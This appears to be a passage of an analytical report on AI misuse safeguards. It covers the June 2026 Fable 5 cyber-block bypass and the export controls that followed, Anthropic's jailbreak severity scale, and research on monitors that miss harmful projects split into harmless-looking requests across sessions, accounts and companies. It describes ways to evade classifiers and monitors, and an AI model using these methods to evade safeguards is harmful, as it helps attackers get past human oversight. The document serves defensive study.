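In a hypothetical example, a tester sends 1,000 requests in the core of a blocked field and 1,000 in a neighbouring field. To count the harmful answers in each field, the tester multiplies the number of requests by the share that pass the classifier and by the share of those answers that help with the blocked goal.

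| | Core of the blocked field | Field next door |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that pass | 0.2% | 95% |
| Share of passed answers that help | 90% | 2% |
| Useful answers | 1.8 | 19 |

The neighbouring domain yields more than ten times as many useful answers as the core domain, even though almost nothing in it is dangerous. A developer who tested only the core domain would see the classifier block 99.8% of requests and conclude that it works.

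The count treats all useful answers as equal, and they rarely are. An answer from the core might solve a problem that has held the attacker up for months, while one from the neighbouring field might save an afternoon in a library. Suppose the specialists give each core answer 50 points and each neighbouring answer 1 point. The core then scores 90 points (1.8 × 50) and the neighbouring field 19, so the core still gives attackers more help. The two scores are equal when a core answer is worth about 10.6 times as much as a neighbouring one (19 ÷ 1.8). The developer should work on the core first if the ratio is higher than that, and on the neighbouring field first if it is lower.

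The tester should also count how many of the needed points the answers cover. If all 19 answers from the neighbouring domain explain the same technique, the attacker has learned only that technique.

The 2% also depends on which requests the tester wrote. An attacker who knows which questions matter would ask only those, and in this example 95% of them would pass. Knowing the right questions helps much less in the core, where the classifier stops nearly all of them. The low share of useful answers is an obstacle for a novice, who would have to pick out the few that matter, but it hardly slows a specialist.

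The tester also needs to send enough requests. If 0.2% of core requests pass the classifier, a tester who sends 1,000 of them has about a one in seven chance of seeing none pass, and might wrongly report that the classifier blocks them all. The tester should therefore send many more requests in the core than in the neighbouring field, where 1,000 are enough for a usable estimate.

Extending the block would also stop many requests whose answers would not have been useful. If the developer made the classifier strict enough to halve the pass rate in the neighbouring domain, without making it any better at picking out the useful answers, it would stop 475 more of the 1,000 requests and remove 9.5 useful answers, or 50 extra blocks for each one. Under the rule for choosing a threshold, a 2% chance that an answer helps justifies a block only if the harm from answering a harmful request is more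 than 49 times the harm from blocking a harmless one. An answer that saves an attacker an afternoon may not meet that standard, but one that replaces a specialist probably would. In real traffic the chance would be far below 2%, because most people who ask about the neighbouring field have no harmful goal, so the required ratio would be higher.

These figures cover only plainly worded requests. To test disguised requests as well, the developer can give red-teamers the same number of hours in each band and score the answers in the same way. The Institute's two times, 5 hours and 10 minutes, come from this kind of comparison, but the Institute did not score the answers, so the times don't show whether any of them helped with the blocked goal.

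## Judging and fixing a reported bypass: the Fable 5 case of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a report about its cybersecurity block led the US government to restrict the model. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws by making requests that resembled routine defensive security work. This is the best-documented case of users getting past a block by asking for a legitimate task close to what the block covers, though some experts say the block did not fail.

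| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 14 June | Security leaders publish an open letter against the controls |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
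| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### From Amazon's report to the export controls

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that his researchers had used the model to obtain "information that could be used in cyberattacks", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

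The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, calls this the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to an AI model.

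It was unclear at first which finding had alarmed the government, but Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed Amazon's report. SiliconANGLE had linked the order to the UK's AI Security Institute, whose red-team lead, Xander Davies, had announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak on the day of the release. The Institute's experts had set out to break the block and got openly malicious answers, whereas the Amazon researchers got help that a defender might also want.

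### The government's reasons

The government acted on national-security grounds and published little. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. CyberScoop reports the administration's reasoning that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too.

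This is a fair inference about who could use the bypass. Writing ordinary-looking requests takes no rare skill, and officials who had just learned of the technique could not know how widely it would work. But it does not follow that an adversary would gain anything from the bypass that other tools did not already offer.

The two sides also give different accounts of what happened before the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined. An Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that by the time Amodei spoke with the administration, it had already told the company that the controls were coming. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have avoided the order by agreeing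 to a patch.

The order was a poor match for the problem because it sorted people by nationality, although the bypass worked for any user. It also covered Mythos 5, which was already available to vetted partners with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's classifiers gave those partners nothing new.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's main argument is that the bypass gave no uplift. It reports that the less capable models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. In its first statement, the company had described the flaws as minor and previously known.

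These comparisons are good evidence of what the researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what the technique could obtain. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the report and told The Atlantic that the researchers had used deliberately insecure code (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many models can find flaws in such code. A better test would apply the same technique to well-defended software whose flaws only a model like Mythos 5 can find, and compare the results with those of the unblocked model. Anthropic's account doesn't describe such a test.

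Anthropic also says that the result fell within its safety margin. That fits the flaw-finding, because Anthropic's rules class searching for flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But the same rules class exploit development as high-risk, and Fable 5 is supposed to block it, so the claim fits the exploit demonstration less well. There, Anthropic has to rely on its other argument, that even Haiku 4.5 could write the same code.

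Finally, Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every company, "essentially halt all new model deployments". The AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, which supports this. But the argument only shows that governments need a higher threshold than the discovery of a jailbreak, not that this jailbreak fell below a sensible threshold.

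### What outside experts could check

Anthropic asked Moussouris to review the report. She had worked at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). She found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", and told The Atlantic that Fable's behaviour was "the model working as intended" for defence.

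Moussouris says Anthropic did not pay her, but the company chose her and gave her the document. According to The Register (2026), she also says she was the only outside expert to read it. Her judgement is therefore informed, but no other independent reader could confirm it.

More than 100 security leaders also objected, in an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, led the group. SC Media says they asked the government to lift the controls. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. They could test the rival models for the issue but not Fable 5 itself, because Anthropic had switched it off two days earlier.

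| Who | What they could examine | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Amazon's findings and, later, the model's safeguards | The order, with few reasons |
| Anthropic | The report, Fable 5 with and without its safeguards, and rival models | A summary of its comparisons |
| Moussouris | The report | Her opinion of it |
| Signatories of the letter | Press accounts and rival models | The letter |
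| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | The safeguards before and after the repair | A favourable view, as reported by Anthropic |

CAISI was best placed to settle the argument because it belonged to the department that had issued the order and could test the safeguards directly. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to restrict the model. However, the public has only Anthropic's account of that view and has not seen the test results.

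Both sides had reasons to present the case in their own favour. SiliconANGLE notes that Anthropic had filed documents for a stock-market listing days before the order and was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. The government would have been embarrassed to concede that it had recalled a model over flaws that a much weaker model could find.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

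After the episode, Anthropic explained how it sorts jailbreaks by the kind of content they release.

A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked but that lies within the safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this class. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing. Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate, because the attacker can do little else with it. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most serious class.

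Suppose one person gets a model to point out an outdated setting in a program, a second gets it to write one working piece of malware, and a third finds a way of asking that makes it write almost any malware. Anthropic would call the first bypass minor, the second narrow and the third universal.

A developer can't always tell a jailbreak's class from the first report. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak has usually tried it on only a few tasks, and the same technique might work on more dangerous ones. The class also depends on where the developer draws its boundaries, because a wider safety margin blocks more requests, so more of the reported bypasses will be minor. Fable 5 had Anthropic's widest margin so far, which makes it less surprising that the early findings fell inside it.

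### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic said that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when to act on a jailbreak. Its draft scale from July, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), is meant to supply one. It scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | It speeds up the work of experts as well as novices |
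| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try without much skill |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public |

The first two axes describe what an attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Capability gain depends on how much hacking knowledge the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak might be hard to weaponise, taking a specialist weeks of careful prompting, and still produce work that impresses professional hackers.

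Anthropic adds the four scores to reach a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is.

The capability-gain score also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbreak produces ten supposed flaws and only one is real, the score goes down because the attacker needs expertise to pick it out. The discoverability score depends partly on what people do after finding a jailbreak. A technique that a trusted researcher reports confidentially scores zero, and the score would presumably rise if someone leaked it.

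Reviewers may raise the level that results from the addition but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, nobody can fix the weakness soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another. The rule protects against a developer that wants to play down an embarrassing finding, but it gives less protection against one that scores the axes too low in the first place.

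*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of a common database attack is CJS-0.

The Amazon technique is concerning on most of the scale, because it worked on several flaws, Moussouris thought it was easy, and newspapers soon described it. The rating therefore depends on capability gain. Anthropic's comparisons suggest there was no gain if reviewers count only the flaws that the Amazon researchers found, but nobody has published a test of what the technique could find in harder software.

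### The same flaw at two dates

Anthropic's Log4Shell example, in which a jailbroken model finds the logging-tool flaw, also shows how the date changes a rating.

1. In December 2021, the capability gain is above zero. Reviewers go on to score the other three axes and add up the results.
2. Today, the capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

The model gives the same answer in both cases. The flaw is also much better known today, which would raise the discoverability score, but reviewers never get as far as scoring it. On this scale, a technique is harmless if it only finds what everyone can already find, however well known the technique is.

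The 2021 case also shows why reviewers need the power to raise a level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, even though the flaw affected an enormous amount of software. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this situation, in which a narrow or unreliable technique finds a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

Ratings go out of date because the baseline moves. A developer that rated a jailbreak high one year may have to rate it again the next, and two reviewers who score the same jailbreak differently six months apart could both be right. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws, and presents it as a sign that AI companies have reached a conclusion the security industry reached years ago. But a CVSS base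 score describes the flaw itself and stays the same over time. The AI scale rates a jailbreak relative to what other models on the market can do, so reviewers have to know that before they can score it.

### What has happened to the scale since

Anthropic has used the scale's vocabulary in its claims about Fable 5.1. It also opened a reward programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, says Anthropic uses the scale to measure the impact of jailbreaks reported through the programme. The post describes this as a change in attitude, because OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks at the time.

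The wider industry has not adopted the draft as it stands. The closest thing to a common standard is the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, which the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November and opened for comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write the framework.

The Forum's version changes how the axes combine by treating capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that adds only a little capability can still gain points by being easy and well known. The Forum's ceiling limits this, which should make false alarms less common. But it also makes an error in judging capability gain more serious, because the other axes can no longer make up for it.

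The Forum also defines the top score on two axes more concretely. A jailbreak scores three for capability gain when the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards, and three for scope when it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack. A tester could check both by experiment. The Forum adds that a zero means a company can handle the finding through its ordinary policies, not that it should ignore it.

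Neither scale sets a level at which a government should restrict a model. Anthropic promises to immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banking systems. An official who accepted the score given to the Amazon report would still have to decide what level justifies a recall and who should make that judgement.

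### The repair and its cost

Although Anthropic argued that the bypass was harmless, it worked with the government to train an improved classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still provide information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure doesn't include the number of attempts behind it or how much the testers varied their wording. It also describes single attempts, so at a 1% success rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That may not matter if, as Anthropic claims, the answers that get through are too vague to use.

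However, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Readers can see how well the repair works but not how many programmers it affects, because Anthropic published no figure for this increase. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users reported that coding tasks were more restricted after the model returned. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to improve the classifier in the following weeks.

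The system now sends the blocked requests to a fallback model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had named among the models that could find the same flaws and reproduce the same exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse some of these requests. But if Anthropic's comparisons are right, blocking the exact tasks in Amazon's report gave almost no protection. The repair is useful only if the same technique would also have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 is much better than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says it has no evidence of that.

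There was still a case for making the repair, since it did less harm than keeping the model off the market. SiliconANGLE quotes the British MP Tom Tugendhat's complaint that dozens of British hospitals and companies lost access overnight. It was also reasonable for Anthropic to close a gap before anyone had worked out how far it went. Two months later, the rules for Fable 5.1 let any user have the model look for flaws in source code. The July classifier had therefore blocked some work that Anthropic soon chose to allow, although Anthropic kept its block on writing exploits.

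### What one patch shows about the next bypass

How hard a bypass is to fix depends on how closely its requests resemble ordinary use. Many jailbreaks use strange wording or formats that ordinary users rarely write, so a developer can train a classifier to block them without affecting many people. But the requests in the Amazon case resembled the daily work of programmers and security teams, so any classifier strict enough to stop them will also stop some of that work.

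A patch of this kind is also harder to extend. Several defensive security tasks require the model to understand a weakness that an attacker could use. After blocking one of these tasks, the developer must either wait for someone to report the next or widen the block to cover them all, which is how Fable 5 came to have such a large margin. Verifying users avoids this choice for approved defenders, but it doesn't help programmers who haven't thought to apply.

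Later tests of Fable 5 are encouraging but address a different threat. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. They found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which puts the cost of finding one above $14,200. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, so this result doesn't rule out a bypass like Amazon's, which opened up one kind of task.

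Even for universal jailbreaks, one failed search does not prove that none exist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum that a safe model should meet, not as proof of security.

The developer also has to learn of a bypass before it can fix it. Amazon's researchers wrote a report that Anthropic eventually saw, but an attacker would have kept the bypass secret. Anthropic promised to monitor the channels for reporting serious jailbreaks around the clock, and it keeps 30 days of traffic so that it can search for misuse itself. Bypass requests that look like ordinary defensive work are hard to spot in that traffic, so the company probably depends heavily on outsiders to report them voluntarily.

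## Catching projects whose single requests look harmless

When a classifier judges an exchange, it can use the conversation that led to it, but not the same person's requests from last week, from another account or to another company's model. Someone can therefore pursue a harmful project through requests that each look like ordinary work, some of them in neighbouring fields that no classifier covers, and the classifier may miss the project even if it judges every request correctly.

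A burglar might ask a chatbot when the shops in a certain street close, how loud a cordless drill is and where to hire a van. Nearly everyone who asks any one of these questions has an innocent reason. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, because the system would have to refuse everyone who asks about hiring a van.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, after using ChatGPT while preparing the attack. The attacker asked, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but did not ask directly how to build a bomb.

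### Divided work in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which contains the bird flu and chikungunya cases, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several users had divided their work. A group in Yemen writing guidance software for rockets and missiles spread the job over many sessions and hid the software's purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into small tasks over later sessions.

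Some projects gave a classifier almost nothing to detect. A Russian buyer used Claude to get round European trade controls through price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which seemed routine. The operators of more than 20 dating apps had Claude play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

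In the five biology cases, the users hid their location to get round Anthropic's regional restrictions and tried to disguise the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but it describes the users as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm, so it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

Knowing a researcher's intentions might not reveal whether a project is harmful either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. Such a scientist could honestly describe the work to a chatbot while helping to make a weapon.

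The classifiers did not stop three of the five projects. In one, a user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the proposal concerned weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or increase its strength. The other two users were redesigning toxins and venoms, largely for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

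Anthropic says the toxin work went largely unimpeded because it had designed that classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. It concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical fields where it can't determine the user's intent.

The reported cases are a selection, and outsiders can't check them without the names. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Apart from one case of copying the model's abilities, none of the reported misuse involved Fable or Mythos models. The stricter blocks on those models may have kept such users away, or a project split across harmless-looking requests may have gone unnoticed. Fable 5 was available for only part of the period.

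### Cisco's tests and OpenAI's bans

Two other findings became public on 25 July 2026, the date CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) gives for a Wall Street Journal investigation. In the first, Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biology, according to Digital Trends. No model was fully resistant, and the success rate reached 88%, according to Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026).

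Five turns in one conversation are much easier for a defender to handle than requests spread over months, because a classifier that reads the whole conversation has all the evidence. Cisco's result therefore suggests that the safeguards it tested handled conversations poorly. A potentially dangerous answer may also fall well short of real uplift.

The second finding was that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Digital Trends reports that biology and terrorism experts who later examined some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. The Decoder notes that it is still unclear whether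 chatbots create a new risk or only make existing information easier to find.

OpenAI suspended the accounts. These users had mostly asked about a forbidden subject in plain terms, which is the easiest kind of misuse to find in stored conversations. Some still got answers before the suspensions, which could only prevent further questions.

OpenAI did not report the users to the authorities, and the law does not require it to. CybersecAsia asks whether it should have. A ban alone leaves a dangerous person free to use another chatbot. But novelists, students and worried parents also ask about poisons, and a company that reported everyone who did would hand many innocent people's private conversations to the police. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, after its investigators have looked into a case.

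### How well monitors detect divided projects

Brown and colleagues tested what an attacker gains by splitting a project into smaller requests. They generated 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker, unguarded models got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised that to 18.7%, and splitting each question into smaller ones raised it to 50.6%.

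GPT-5 still declined about half of the smaller questions, which means many did not look harmless. The test also used multiple-choice questions, which measure only knowledge. But dividing the work helped most against the models that refused most firmly, so stronger refusal training may push attackers towards this method.

The researchers then measured how well a guard model could recognise each kind of request, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

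| Guard model | Ordinary jailbreaks | Divided requests |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on examples of the same attack | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The guard was worse at recognising divided requests than jailbreaks, even after training on the same attack. Brown and colleagues therefore tried judging users instead of single requests, using a monitor that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and examined them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the small guard model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger model that was better at reasoning over the collection.

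Large amounts of harmless traffic from the same user still caused many more false alarms. A monitor that covered only recent requests failed completely in that situation, because it no longer included the older suspicious ones. The method also assumes that the company can trace every request to one person.

A monitor may catch a harmful project but flag it too early or too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 machine-written records of AI agents. In some records, the agent carried out a harmful task that a user had split into three to 13 requests. A flag counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the user's goal.

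In one record, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the work before there was any reason to stop it, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

Most set-ups caught between 78% and 96% of the divided tasks when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless ones. The best set-up flagged only about half at the right time, and nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. Even that figure is inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same data. When they fixed the threshold in advance for one of the monitoring models, the scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

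Most of the monitor models also flagged between 28% and 48% of the records in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives, which makes sense if the aim is to stop an agent. But a company deciding whether to trust an account might reasonably count a refused request as evidence, since the person still made it.

The tests are probably easier than real use. One model generated all the agents' actions and tool results, and according to the paper, good scores don't show how well the monitor would catch attackers who deliberately try to evade it. Flagging 10% of harmless projects would also be unworkable at scale. If one project in a million is harmful, a monitor that catches 96% of harmful projects at that rate would flag about 100,000 harmless ones for each harmful one it caught.

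### How the evidence adds up

A weak signal can become a strong one if it keeps recurring. In this invented example, one project in a million is harmful, and each request a monitor sees is twice as likely to come from a harmful project as from a benign one. Each request then doubles the odds that the project is harmful:

odds after n requests = odds at the start × 2ⁿ

The odds are the chance that the project is harmful divided by the chance that it is not. For a rare event, the odds nearly equal the probability.

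| Requests seen | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the project is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 97% |

Suppose there are a million harmless projects and one harmful one. At each step, half of the harmless projects that have matched the harmful project's requests so far match its next request too. After 10 steps, about 977 harmless projects still match, so a matching project has about a 0.1% chance of being the harmful one. After 20 steps, about one harmless project still matches, so the chance is roughly even.

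The company can respond differently at each stage. At 0.1%, a ban would be wrong 999 times in 1,000, but sending the next risky request to a weaker model might be justified. At 51%, a ban would still be wrong about half the time, but a trained investigator would have good reason to look into the case.

The result depends heavily on how strong each signal is. If each request were only 1.5 times as likely in a harmful project as in a harmless one, 20 of them would raise the probability that the project is harmful to about 0.3%, not 51%. Nobody has published a reliable value of this ratio for real requests, and the starting rate of one in a million is also a guess.

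The requests must also be independent, meaning that each one adds new evidence. Twenty requests made up of five questions with three follow-ups each may be worth little more than five independent requests, which gives 0.003%. Independence also fails for the innocent people who most resemble attackers. A vaccine laboratory that asks one question about growing a virus will probably ask 19 more, because that is its job. A monitor that treated all 20 as separate evidence would flag the laboratory because of a single fact, that it works on viruses.

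### Several accounts and several companies

Spreading the requests across accounts weakens this evidence. If the same 20 requests come from two accounts, each account makes 10 and reaches 0.1%. With four accounts, each reaches 0.003%. A company that judges each account separately then has no strong reason to look at any of them. The same happens when someone splits the requests between two companies' models, and in that case neither company has the full record.

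A project's requests can also be split unevenly. The platform behind the chikungunya request sent elsewhere anything Claude would refuse, so the most suspicious requests were missing from Anthropic's record. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the network that hid the users' location. The operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit research from the same project that was worded more mildly.

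A single ban can do little to stop a well-funded user. In a much larger operation, Anthropic says, operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

An account can also mislead by combining several people's requests. The smallpox-family grant application came through a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers from one account. Adding up the requests from that account would mix one person's suspicious questions with other people's harmless ones, and an investigator might blame the wrong customer.

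Investigators can recover some of the lost evidence by linking accounts. Anthropic found that the reseller had logged in through internet connections also used by a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. If a link is correct, two records of 10 requests become one of 20, and the probability in the example rises from 0.1% to 51%. But a wrong link can make two innocent people look like one dangerous person. Such mistakes can easily happen on a university network, where thousands of people may share a connection.

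### What the defences cost

Besides classifiers, Anthropic uses access controls and offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they have taken place. Offline monitoring can use a slower, more capable model and compare many sessions. But Pramod and colleagues call any monitor a surveillance mechanism, and monitoring across sessions reveals more about a person than checking one message does. Someone's questions over several months may show an illness, a legal dispute or an unannounced invention.

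Reviewers can only examine what the company has kept. Under a 30-day limit like the one on Anthropic's most capable models, someone who sent one suspicious request a week would never have more than five on file. In the example, the probability would stay at 0.003% however long the project lasted. Longer storage would preserve more evidence, but it would also expose more private material to theft, court orders and snooping by employees.

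A company could store only each user's most suspicious requests, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does, and delete the rest. This stores less text, but what remains is the part most likely to embarrass an innocent person. Storing only a running score would protect privacy better, but then neither the user nor an investigator could check why the score was high.

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their conversations and cannot review them later. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content, and even after the bans its users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same arrangement. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires some retention, but its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company still allows zero data retention on Opus 5. Hospitals and law firms have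 good reasons to want it, and removing it for everyone would make the model harder for them to use.

Account trust signals depend less on the conversation itself. Anthropic says it is adding a range of them to its classifiers' decisions, partly to reduce wrongful blocks. It has not listed them, but a long, consistent history or a confirmed employer would be natural choices. If users who disguised their location were 32 times as likely to run harmful projects, that signal alone would count as much as five requests in the example. But the true figure may be far lower, since people also hide their location to avoid censorship, protect their privacy or use a service that is unavailable at home. Newcomers and independent researchers would also start at a disadvantage.

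Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all its bans. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they organise their work rather than in their technical skill, which supports looking at how requests fit together. But the sample includes only people who were caught, so it can't show how many organised their work well enough to escape.

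A mistaken ban may take away a legitimate user's tools and records in the middle of a project, while a ban may set a determined attacker back only a few days. Identity checks can make bans harder to evade, because each new account needs another real or stolen identity. But they also shut out people who lack the right documents or live in a country the company does not serve, and they require everyone else to give up their anonymity.

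Anthropic argues that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. Verifying users would not by itself have settled the chikungunya case, because a genuine institution can still do work that worries outsiders. An approved scientist could also split a project into requests that each look harmless, so companies would still need to monitor the people they trust.

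When a project is split across several companies' models, no single company can see all the evidence. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with the other AI companies affected and with governments. Sharing only after an investigation limits the number of innocent people whose details leave the company. Routinely sharing suspicion scores would catch more split projects, but one company's mistake could then block a researcher from every major model.
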